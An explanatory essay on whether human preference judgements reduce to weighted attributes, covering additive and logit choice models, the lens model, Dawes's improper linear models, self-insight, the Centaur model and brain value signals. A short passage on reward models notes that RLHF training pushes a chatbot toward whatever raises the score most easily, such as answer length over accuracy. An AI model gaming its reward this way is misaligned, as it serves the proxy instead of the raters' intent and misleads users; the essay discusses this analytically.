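# Human introspection and whether preference judgements can be reduced to components an AI could model

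## What would it mean to reduce a preference judgement to components?

A preference judgement is a person's own verdict that one option is better than another, or on how good an option is. Someone makes one when they decide they would rather rent the flat by the park than the one above the bakery, or when they give a film four stars out of five. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long suspected that these verdicts have parts. On this view, a person notices several things about each option, cares about some more than others, and forms an overall view from them. Psychologists have also asked whether people can say what the parts are. More recently, both questions have become important to companies that build AI chatbots, because they train their systems on large numbers of these verdicts.

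The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective only in the sense that it belongs to someone, unlike a claim that one option is simply better. The entry also distinguishes a total preference, which takes everything into account, from partial preferences, which each concern one aspect. A committee choosing a building design may prefer one on cost, another on looks and a third on fire safety, but it still has to choose one. Reducing a preference judgement to components means explaining the total preference in terms of such aspects.

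An attribute is a quality of an option as a person perceives it, such as how roomy, light or quiet a flat seems. A cue is a measurable feature from which a person infers an attribute, such as floor area in square metres, window size or decibels at the kerb. A weight is a number that represents how much a difference in one attribute or cue changes the judgement.

The contrast between attributes and cues owes much to the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. In this model, people cannot directly observe what they are judging, such as the severity of a disease or tomorrow's weather, so they infer it from fallible cues. The cues stand between the object and the judgement like a lens. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) relays a distinction between "surface" data, which the person has to hand, and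 the "depth" conditions that the person infers.

Cues and attributes do not correspond one to one. High ceilings and pale walls can both make a small flat feel roomy, and being on the sixth floor may make a flat both lighter and quieter. A model that uses floor area may therefore predict a renter's choices well for months and then fail on a small flat with high ceilings, because the renter cared about roominess rather than floor area.

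### The additive model

The simplest way to put the components back together is to multiply each attribute by its weight and add up the results:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In this formula, called the additive model, x₁ to xₙ are the option's attributes as numbers, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and u(x) is the option's overall score. For example, a renter who cares about size, light and quiet might rate two flats on each from 0 to 1.

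| | Weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Light | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Quiet | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score | | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Flat A scores 0.40 for size, 0.12 for light and 0.10 for quiet, a total of 0.62. Flat B scores 0.25, 0.27 and 0.12, a total of 0.64, so it ranks first by 0.02. A small error in the weights could reverse that ranking. If 0.05 of the weight moved from light to size, A would score 0.64 and B 0.62.

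A weight also has meaning only relative to the scale it multiplies. A renter will give size a large weight if its scale of 0 to 1 runs from a bedsit to a mansion, but hardly any if it runs from 50 to 55 square metres. "Size matters more to me than light" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says which differences in size and light they mean. This is one reason to take care when comparing the weights people state with the weights inferred from their choices.

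Researchers can obtain weights by asking people for them or by fitting them to people's judgements. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) describes the standard way of fitting, which is to collect many judgements from the same person, write each as a weighted sum of cues plus an error term, and use regression to find the weights that leave the least error.

### From scores to choices

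People do not choose the same way every time, so modellers usually turn the scores into a probability. The most common formula is the logistic choice rule:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u(B) − u(A))))

The number b sets how closely choices follow scores. At b = 0 the renter chooses at random, and when b is large the renter nearly always chooses the higher-scoring flat. With b = 10, the gap of 0.02 between the two flats gives B a 55% chance of being chosen. A gap of 0.2 would raise that to 88%.

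In a piece for ACCESS Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden, who put this kind of model to practical use in the early 1970s, credits earlier psychological work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. In the economists' version, the randomness can come from what the researcher doesn't know rather than from the chooser. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) splits the utility of an option into a part that the researcher knows, up to some parameters, and a remainder that the researcher treats as random. If the remainder follows one particular distribution, the logistic rule results. A 55% chance of choosing B could therefore mean that the renter wavers, or that the renter's preference is steady but the researcher hasn't measured something that affects it, such as the kitchen.

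Bierlaire points out in *Derivation of the logit model* that choices determine only the product of the scale b and each weight. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with b = 10 predict exactly the same choices as weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 with b = 5. Researchers therefore fix one of the two by convention, often by setting b to 1 or by making the weights sum to 1. The ratios between weights are the same under either convention, so one can still say that size counts two and a half times as much as quiet on the scales in use. But one can't tell from the choices how strongly the renter feels about these attributes separately from how erratically the renter chooses.

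### When adding is the wrong operation

Any single score, additive or otherwise, requires that preferences do not run in a circle. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate and hot chocolate to tea, no score fits, because tea would have to score higher than itself. The additive model also requires attributes to contribute independently, so that an extra ten square metres is worth the same whatever the rest of the flat is like.

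Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, shows that, subject to some technical assumptions, an additive score can represent a person's trade-offs between two attributes if and only if those trade-offs always follow a certain rule. For example, if a renter thinks moving from 40 to 50 square metres is worth exactly the rise in rent from 800 to 900, and moving from 70 to 85 square metres is worth that same rise, then the two moves must also be worth the same at higher rents. If moving from 40 to 50 is worth a rise from 1,500 to 1,620, moving from 70 to 85 must be too.

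Breaking it need not be irrational. Morton imagines a house-buyer who would use extra space for parties. The space has value if the price of the house leaves enough money to throw them, but otherwise it is just more to clean. Health economists meet a starker case when they value extra years of life. A treatment that adds no time is worth nothing, however good the health it would have brought, so they multiply length of life by its quality. These judgements still have components, but they interact, so there is no single answer to how much space counts for. Kaufmann and colleagues add that when a process is not additive, it may be impossible to assess the importance of an individual cue.

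### Three senses of reduction

If an additive model forecasts someone's choices, three different claims could follow, and people often confuse them. A preference judgement is *reducible in prediction* if a model built from components forecasts it well. It is *reducible in process* if the model's components correspond to steps or quantities in the person's mind or brain. It is *transparently reducible* if it is reducible in process and the person can report the components correctly.

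A model can predict a person's choices correctly even if the person decides by a different process. Suppose a renter is choosing between flats that are either large or small, light or dark, and quiet or noisy. The renter always takes the larger flat, considers light only if the sizes tie, and considers noise only if light ties too. The renter never adds anything up, yet an additive model with weights of 4 for size, 2 for light and 1 for quiet reproduces every choice, because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together. The difference shows only when the flats vary by degrees. Offered a dark, noisy flat with a size rating of 0.6 and a bright, silent one rated 0.5, the renter takes the first, but the model scores them at 2.4 and 5 and predicts the second.

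Shortcuts like this are common. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants choose between homes to rent or films to watch, then fitted a full weighted sum and several simplifying rules to each person's choices. The full weighted sum fit best for only 40% of participants.

The psychologist Paul Hoffman named the gap between predicting a judgement and describing the process behind it. The judges studied at the time were clinicians, who assessed traits such as intelligence or sociability from a patient's test scores. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, supposes that X + Y predicts a judge's verdicts from two scores with 95% accuracy. The square root of X² + Y² + 2XY would predict them just as accurately, because the two expressions are always equal for positive scores.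 Nobody could tell from the verdicts which calculation the judge was doing, if either. Hoffman took the term *paramorphic* from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, which optical tests can distinguish. A paramorphic model reproduces a judge's outputs without establishing what produced them, just as the chemical formula gives a mineral's composition without its crystal structure.

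This did not trouble Hoffman, who thought that predicting well was all a scientific model had to do. That view is reasonable for forecasting cases that resemble past ones, but less so for working out what the judge would say about an unfamiliar case, as the renter with the tie-breaking rule shows.

A person's judgement process can also match the model without the person knowing it. A renter's brain might really combine size, light and quiet with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the renter sincerely says that light matters most. The match between the weights a person reports and the weights estimated from their judgements is called self-insight. Hoffman used an early measure of it, asking judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information they had used. Two of the judges had each rated the intelligence of 100 people, using nine scores per person. For one judge, a weighted sum of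 the scores correlated 0.948 with the ratings, about as high as the judge's own consistency allowed, but the points differed noticeably from the fitted weights on three of the nine scores. For the other, the correlation was lower, at 0.829, but the points agreed closely with the fitted weights. These two cases show that a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate self-report, but they involved judgements of fact and are too few to show how common either pattern is.

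In Hoffman's most curious case, a counselling psychologist he calls D described an elaborate method for judging sociability, in which some scores mattered only in pairs and only at the extremes. Hoffman's model of that method correlated 0.88 with D's judgements, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think themselves more complex than they are, though he admitted that this was a sample of one. But by his own argument about square roots, a simple sum can closely imitate a complicated process, so D's description may still have been roughly right.

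### Introspection and inference

A correct report need not come from introspection, which here means learning about one's own mental states or processes by a route that outside observers do not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) contrasts it with learning about oneself as one learns about anybody else, for example by concluding that one must like Thai food after noticing how often one drives across town for it. Morris and colleagues compare hearing a song in your head with working out that one must be playing there because you have been humming it. If people know their own weights only by inferring them from their behaviour, anyone with a record of their choices could know them as well, and asking would add little. Such inference also leaves more room for confabulation, which is a sincere explanation of one's own judgement that does not describe what produced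 it.

Morris and colleagues test this contrast. One person makes a series of choices and then reports the weights behind them, while a stranger sees the same choices and guesses the weights. If the stranger does equally well, inference is enough to explain the chooser's accuracy. If the chooser does better, the chooser had information that the stranger lacked, but that information might not come from introspection. A person from Manhattan could correctly infer their own weights from knowing that Manhattanites give up space for location, without introspecting on the choice.

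Introspection also has widely accepted limits. It covers only current or very recent mental states, so explaining why one took a flat last year relies partly on memory and partly on reconstruction. Philosophers also generally agree that people can't introspect the early stages of vision. A renter may well be able to notice that a flat feels light and that this counts in its favour, without being able to introspect how window size and wall colour produced the feeling. If so, people should be better at reporting attributes, such as lightness, than cues, such as window size.

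### Reward models

This matters for reward models, which are software that learns from human ratings or comparisons to score an AI system's outputs as people would. They are a central part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit the reward model so that the difference between its two scores predicts the pick, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The formula, given in *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the method, is the logistic choice rule with b set to 1. Developers rely on such comparisons most when nothing can check the answer, as with a poem or the tone of a condolence letter. The score is one number, and Lambert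 lists what goes into it: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the layout of the screen. From it, a developer cannot tell whether raters liked an answer because it was accurate or because it was long, and training pushes the chatbot towards whichever raises the score more easily. If raters could correctly report the components of their judgements, the developer could ask for them, discover that length carries a weight no rater would defend, and remove it. If the judgements are reducible only in prediction, the developer can still fit a weight to word count, but has little reason to trust it on answers unlike the ones the raters saw.

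## How well do a few weighted attributes predict what people choose?

Fitting weights to people's judgements is much older than training chatbots. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) recounts that Henry Wallace, later vice-president under Roosevelt, proposed it in a 1923 article as a way to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists now call the method policy capturing, because it treats a person's way of judging as a policy that a formula might capture.

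*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) sets out the procedure. The researcher expresses the cues as numbers, varies them across many cases, collects the judge's rating of each case and fits the weights by regression. For a renter, the researcher might write 60 listings that differ in floor area, window size and street noise, and ask for a mark out of ten for each. If the marks rise by one point for every ten extra square metres, with windows and noise held equal, the weight on floor area is 0.1 per square metre. The researcher then checks whether the weights predict the renter's marks for new listings, because any regression fits its own cases partly by luck. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 cases per cue, so 60 listings is about right for three cues. With fewer, the researcher may predict new cases better by giving every cue the same weight.

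### The lens model equation

Most of this research has dealt with judgements that can turn out right or wrong, such as a diagnosis or a forecast of a student's grades. Researchers can then run two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the judgements and the other predicting the truth. The lens model equation, which Tucker put into its usual form in 1964, connects the two:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

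The judge's achievement, rₐ, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and Rₛ measures how well another weighted sum predicts the judgements. G is the correlation between the predictions of these two sums, so it is high when the judge's weights are close to those that best predict the truth. C is the correlation between the errors of the two sums. It is positive when the judge responds to something related to the truth that the sums leave out, such as an unrecorded cue or two cues that matter only in combination.

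Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper collected these figures for 259 task environments from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. Achievement averaged 0.55 and Rₛ averaged 0.80. The version they published in 2008 covers 249 environments from 86 papers, and its abstract also describes achievement as fairly high on average.

Rₛ is the only one of these figures that applies to preferences, because a preference has no external truth to match. A correlation of 0.80 means that the weighted sum accounts for 64% of the variation in a judge's ratings, which is a lot for a formula that ignores moods, changes of mind and interactions between cues. But the figure is somewhat too high, because researchers normally compute Rₛ on the same judgements they used to fit the weights, and in a quarter of the environments people made 25 judgements or fewer. With 25 judgements, five cues unrelated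 to the ratings would still produce a correlation of roughly 0.45 by chance. Most of the environments were also laboratory tasks, often with only two or three cues.

### Replacing judges with models of them

Goldberg tested whether a formula that imitates a judge could also do the judge's job. Each of 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then compared its accuracy with the psychologist's.

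The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 25 of the 29 models more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. Clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more in this task than any sum of them.

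The lens model equation explains why a model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge. The model applies the same weights every time, so its accuracy is G·Rₑ. The judge gets tired, bored or distracted, so their consistency, Rₛ, falls below 1. The term containing C favours the judge, but it is usually small. In Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, the models' accuracy averaged an estimated 0.64, against 0.55 for the judges. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, found that the models' advantage grew once they corrected for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies.

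Dawes knew of one published exception. Bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, while models of their judgements were right 72% of the time. But several of the financial ratios used for the predictions had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them to correct this, 72% of the models predicted better than the loan officers they were based on.

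Dawes then asked whether the models' success depended on the judges' particular weights. He and his colleague Corrigan built 10,000 models for each of five tasks, choosing the weights at random but making each cue count in the sensible direction. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The figures below are average correlations with the correct answers.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
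|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights predicted about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights predicted better in every task. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for and whether it counts for or against, but poor at combining the information. Prediction therefore depended heavily on which components were included and very little on their exact weights.

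Dawes also described a case closer to a preference, in which 27 people in Oregon recorded how often they made love and how often they argued with their partners, and rated how happy they were together. The rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguing correlated 0.40 with the happiness ratings, though neither rate alone was a significant predictor. Among 28 couples in Texas the correlation was 0.81, perhaps because they gave their ratings after keeping the tally. The two rates are cues that track whatever people are weighing when they say they are happy, but a happy marriage doesn't consist of them.

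The case for replacing a judge with a model is harder to make for preferences. When a clinician and a model of that clinician disagree, a diagnosis can show which was right. But if a renter turns down a flat that a model of the renter scores highly, no similar test can show whether the renter was careless or noticed something the model leaves out, such as a kitchen with no window.

### Why good predictions leave the weights open

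With weights of 0.5 for size, 0.3 for light and 0.2 for quiet, flat B beat flat A by 0.64 to 0.62. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, B still wins, by 0.73 to 0.51. Choosing B therefore fits a renter who cares most about size and one who cares most about light equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a choice on which they disagree, such as B against a flat rated 1.0 for size, 0.3 for light and 0.5 for quiet. The first renter would prefer the new flat, by 0.69 to 0.64, while the second would prefer B, by 0.73 to 0.50.

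Choices that distinguish one set of weights from another can be rare. Dawes gives the example of two scores with reversed weights, X + 2Y and 2X + Y. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two scores correlate 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of r, the scores correlate (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). At r = 0.8 this comes to 0.98, and no ordinary set of ratings would distinguish them. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum, because moving away from the best weights barely reduces the fit.

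Suppose the large flats in some city are nearly always the bright ones. A renter who loves space and a renter who loves light will then give almost every flat similar ratings. A regression on one renter's ratings may put most of the weight on size in one sample of listings and on light in the next, yet predict equally well both times. Finding out which attribute the renter values requires their ratings of the few flats where size and light differ, such as a large, dark one.

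Many researchers get round this by making up cases in which the cues vary independently. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 62% of the laboratory studies used uncorrelated cues, but every field study had some correlation among its cues. The weights are therefore hardest to estimate in the settings that most resemble real choices. But with invented cases, the renter must judge flats that the market seldom offers, and may not judge them in the usual way.

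A model can also fit well when its formula is wrong. The ellipses in Dawes's table had three features, and the experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying the features in pairs and adding the three products, so no feature contributed anything on its own. Yet a plain sum with equal weights correlated 0.97 with the true values. Dawes's explanation is that a sum works well whenever a higher value of each feature goes with a higher outcome, regardless of the values of the other features.

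### When trade-offs shift

With three or more attributes, and under some technical assumptions, an additive score can represent a person's preferences exactly if and only if the trade-offs among any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. This condition is fairly strict, but the modeller can still rescale each attribute before adding them up, for example so that the tenth extra square metre adds less than the first.

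A renter might compare flats by floor area, distance from the station and whether there is a parking space. If a flat has no parking, the renter would take the train, and would give up two square metres of floor area to be a minute closer to the station. With parking, the renter would drive and wouldn't give up any space to be closer. The trade-off between area and distance depends on parking, so no single weight on distance is correct. A regression on flats with and without parking would produce a weight of perhaps one square metre per minute, which is wrong in both cases.

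Professionals' judgements can work like this too. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, found that experts judging how disturbed a patient was gave extra weight to whichever information was more pathological, and did so more than novices. The same test score therefore counts for more when it is the worst in the patient's file than when another is worse. In Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, C averaged 0.17 in environments with expert judges and 0.03 in those with novices. The difference could mean that experts were using interactions, or that they were using cues the researchers hadn't recorded.

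The other options on offer can also change how people trade one attribute against another. Suppose a renter is torn between a large, dark flat and a small, bright one. An agent then adds a third, which is as dark as the first but slightly smaller. Hardly anyone would choose it over the first flat, but adding it can make people more likely to choose the first flat over the bright one. Psychologists and marketing researchers call this the attraction effect. They find it more reliably when they describe the options with a few numbers than when they use pictures or real goods.

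If each flat has a fixed score, adding a third flat shouldn't make people more likely to choose the large one. Under the logistic rule, the odds of choosing the large flat over the bright one depend only on the difference between their scores. If they start level and the third flat takes 4% of choices, each should fall from 50% to 48%. No set of weights could produce a rise to 55% for the large flat unless the weights changed when the third flat was added. The modeller could let the weights depend on the set of options, or add a component such as "clearly better than something else here", but a flat's score would then depend on the other flats on offer.

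People may also avoid trade-offs altogether. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, compare the full weighted sum with several shortcuts, including deciding by a single attribute and tie-breaking rules like that of the renter who always took the larger flat. They note that people struggle to weigh more than about three cues and find trade-offs both difficult and uncomfortable. Yet sensible rules usually recommend the same option, and the ones they studied disagreed in only 8 to 30% of the cases they examined. This may be why Rₛ did not tend to fall as the number of cues rose in their later collection, even if people were weighing a smaller and smaller share of the cues.

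A person may not have one stable rule, either. Brunswik thought that people swap cues as circumstances require, relying on window size when a listing gives it and on photographs when it doesn't. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that their method can't detect this, because it estimates a single set of weights for each person across all cases.

### Inconsistency or missing structure

When an additive model reaches a correlation of 0.80 with somebody's ratings, it may fall short of a perfect correlation because the person rates inconsistently or because the model is missing something. A noise ceiling helps to separate these explanations. It estimates the best score any model could reach, given the unpredictable variation in the measurements. Without one, as *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities* explains, nobody can tell whether the model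 or the measurement is limiting the score.

A researcher could estimate the ceiling for a renter by asking them to mark the same listings twice, several weeks apart. Suppose each mark is the sum of a stable part and a random error. If the two sets of marks correlate at r, the stable part accounts for a share r of the variation, and a perfect model of it would correlate √r with either set, which is the ceiling. When r is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80, so an additive model that reaches 0.80 captures the whole stable part. When r is 0.90, the ceiling is about 0.95, and an additive model that reaches 0.80 would miss a stable pattern that accounts for 26% of the variation.

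Karelaia and Hogarth call Rₛ "response consistency", but it can fall below 1 either because a judge is inconsistent or because the judge consistently follows a rule too complicated for a weighted sum to capture. Goldberg's data give a hint about which matters more. He reports that, for many clinical judgements, a weighted sum predicts judges roughly as well as their own reliability allows. Among his 29 psychologists, Rₛ was 0.77 for the typical individual and 0.89 for the average of all their ratings. Averaging cancels random errors, so a good part of the gap was probably noise. But it also cancels quirks that individual psychologists applied consistently, which a model of one person's preferences ought to include.

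A ceiling on model accuracy that works for one kind of judgement can mislead for another. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* estimates its ceiling from how inconsistently participants labelled the emotions in the same set of faces, which is reasonable for a model meant to predict people in general. With preferences, though, two renters who disagree about a flat may each be consistent, and a ceiling based on their disagreement would treat real differences in taste as noise.

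### What flexible models add

Researchers can also look for missing structure by comparing a simple formula with a flexible learned model, such as a neural network. No model can predict random lapses, so if the network predicts new choices better than the formula does, the formula must have left something out. The true predictability of people's choices then lies between the network's score and the noise ceiling.

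*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to 9,831 choices between pairs of gambles. A gamble is already described by its components, which are its possible payoffs and their probabilities. The classic theory, expected utility, converts each payoff into a subjective value, multiplies it by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory also assumes that people can distort the probabilities, for instance by treating a small chance as larger than it is. Peterson and colleagues kept each theory's arithmetic but used a neural network to learn the conversions from the data. They then removed the constraints one at a time, ending with a network that took in both gambles and could combine their payoffs and probabilities in any way. They scored each model by how often it predicted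 which gamble most people would choose.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned values | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned values and probabilities | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of classic theories | 84.15% |

The simplest of these theories was right about four times in five, and a completely unconstrained model made only about 18% fewer mistakes. That improvement reflected a real pattern in people's choices, which the researchers were able to identify. Predictions improved a great deal when the value of a payoff could depend on the payoffs in the rival gamble, but only slightly when it could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble. People apparently valued each gamble in light of the other, whereas any fixed score assumes that they value each one separately and then compare the totals.

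The mixture in the last row recovers nearly all of this with parts a person can understand. It blends two ways of valuing payoffs and two ways of treating probabilities, depending on the pair of gambles on offer. One of the value curves gives losses extra weight, and the other treats gains and losses alike. When every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, the model skips the calculation and assigns a fixed chance of error. These results describe what most people chose, so they are weaker evidence about individuals, but the mixture also predicted individual participants a little better than the best standard version of prospect theory. The learned theories' advantage depended on large samples. On samples as small as those in earlier research, theories that people had devised tended to beat them.

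In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage in two-player games. Their network predicted more than 90,000 decisions better than the leading theories did.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. In those experiments, about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data it had not seen better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. On average, it gave the response a person actually made a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models (geometric means, calculated from the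 published log-likelihoods). It also did well on tasks with a new cover story or an extra option, and on logic problems, a type of task excluded from its training.

Centaur doesn't use weighted attributes in the usual sense. It has about 70 billion parameters, and no single one represents how much a renter cares about light. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanisms by which people think. The paper adds that the same method could model any behavioural data, including data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects that a system with no cognition could pass tests that compare only outputs. It accuses Centaur's supporters of assuming functionalism without arguing for it. Functionalism is roughly the view that a mind is defined by what it does rather than by what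 it is made of.

Two results in the original paper partly answer the critics. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it, although nobody had trained it on response times. It also predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. The first result is evidence that Centaur does more than copy choices, though a model could learn which choices are hard without finding them hard for the reasons people do. The second shows only that Centaur has learned about humans, which doesn't address the critics' complaint that the same training would have worked just as well on something else.

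A better defence is that a model without readable components can help researchers find some. Binz and colleagues show this with an experiment where people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices, and it suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted better than the weighted sum and the two shortcuts that earlier researchers had considered, but much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5, where lower is better. They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. When they replaced the strict tie-break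 with a weighted average of the two shortcuts, the score fell to 71.7. The resulting formula is short and predicts about as well as Centaur, but that doesn't establish that anyone in the experiment was averaging two shortcuts.

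## What does the brain combine when it values something?

We can't tell from choices alone whether a formula matches the process behind them, so neuroscientists have looked for the formula's parts in the brain. If people add up weighted attributes, some brain activity should track the value of each attribute, and some should track the total.

Most of this work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into cubes called voxels, often about 3 millimetres wide, each containing many thousands of neurons. Researchers check whether the signal in a region rises and falls with a measured quantity, such as how much the person likes what is on the screen.

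### A common value signal

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the brain region that tracks liking most reliably. It lies low on the brain's midline, behind the forehead, and overlaps with the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* describes a meta-analysis in which several regions responded to the value of rewards such as food and money, but only vmPFC activity tracked value for every kind of reward when each was analysed separately. Neuroscientists call this shared signal a common currency, a single scale on which someone could compare having lunch with carrying on reading.

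This looks a lot like the score u(x) in the additive model, but the signal also depends on what the person is trying to do. According to *Under construction*, a review of how the frontal lobes contribute to value, the attributes that correlate with vmPFC activity change when experimenters tell people to focus on how tasty or how healthy foods are. The signal also adapts when people have to choose things they dislike. The review concludes that the signal can reflect how well an option serves the current goal, rather than how much pleasure it would bring. A dieter's vmPFC might therefore respond more to cake on Monday and more to salad on Tuesday, and a scan wouldn't show which response was closer to what the dieter cares about on reflection.

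### Looks and meaning

Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel (2013), in *Stimulus Value Signals in Ventromedial PFC Reflect the Integration of Attribute Value*, looked for the attributes that make up an object's total value. They used grey T-shirts printed with Korean words because they could measure the shirts' attributes separately. The 36 participants, none of whom knew any Korean, first rated how much they liked the look of each word, which had its own colour and typeface. They separately rated how much they liked the meanings of the English translations, which ranged from "suicide" to "love". Over the next two days they learned what half of the words on the shirts meant. Finally, in the scanner, they rated how much they would like to own each shirt, knowing that they would receive one of them.

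When Lim and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to these ratings, the average weight was 0.66 for meaning and 0.17 for looks. The two attributes did not interact significantly, so a simple weighted sum seems about right. The weight on looks is probably too low, because people rated looks less consistently than meaning, and random error in a predictor pulls its fitted weight towards zero. The researchers also excluded seven people under criteria set in advance, mostly because their ratings were too unstable, so the result describes people with fairly settled tastes in T-shirts.

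In the scanner, activity in the fusiform gyrus, which helps process visual form, tracked how much people liked a word's look. Activity in the posterior superior temporal gyrus, which helps process language, tracked how much they liked its meaning. Activity in the vmPFC tracked the overall rating. While people were valuing the shirts, vmPFC activity was also linked to activity in the fusiform gyrus and, only for words they had learned, in the temporal region. These results would fit with the fusiform and temporal regions each computing the value of one attribute and the vmPFC combining them. The evidence is weaker for the temporal region, because its responses to meaning and to looks did not differ significantly.

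vmPFC activity also correlated with the value of each attribute, but this does not show that the attributes are separately present there. A signal that carried only the total would correlate with both, because improving either attribute raises the total. The opposite mistake is possible too. Lim and colleagues point out that what looks like a total could come from a mixture of neurons that each respond to one attribute, since a voxel averages over all of them.

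Other research extends these findings beyond T-shirts. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* found information in the vmPFC about how tasty and healthy foods were, and about how much money people would get, how much someone else would get and how fair the outcome was. In *Dynamic Construction of Stimulus Values in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Harris, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) used scalp electrodes to measure the timing of brain activity while people evaluated foods. Activity related to value first appeared towards the back of the head, 150 to 250 milliseconds after the food came into view, and had moved to the front by 700 to 800 milliseconds. That order fits a brain that processes attributes first and a total later, although scalp electrodes show only roughly where activity comes from.

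### Nutrients in food

In the T-shirt experiment, the researchers chose the two attributes in advance. Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty (2017) tried to find out which attributes people use when they value food, in *Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex*. They scanned 23 hungry people, who bid between $0 and $3 for each of 56 foods, including Kit Kats, cauliflower, salami and strawberry yogurt, during the scan. At the end, a computer picked one bid and drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price and got the food. Participants did best by bidding what the food was worth to them, because a higher bid risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing out.

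Participants learned only after the scan that they would also have to rate how much fat, carbohydrate, protein, vitamins, sugar and salt each food contained. Suzuki and colleagues fitted weighted sums using every possible combination of these ratings and tested each on foods left out of the fitting. The best combination was fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins. It distinguished high-value foods from low-value ones 69.95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions correlated with the actual bids at about 0.45, leaving about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that past experience with a food also matters. People's beliefs about the nutrients predicted their bids better than the foods' actual contents did, which is expected if people value foods as they perceive them.

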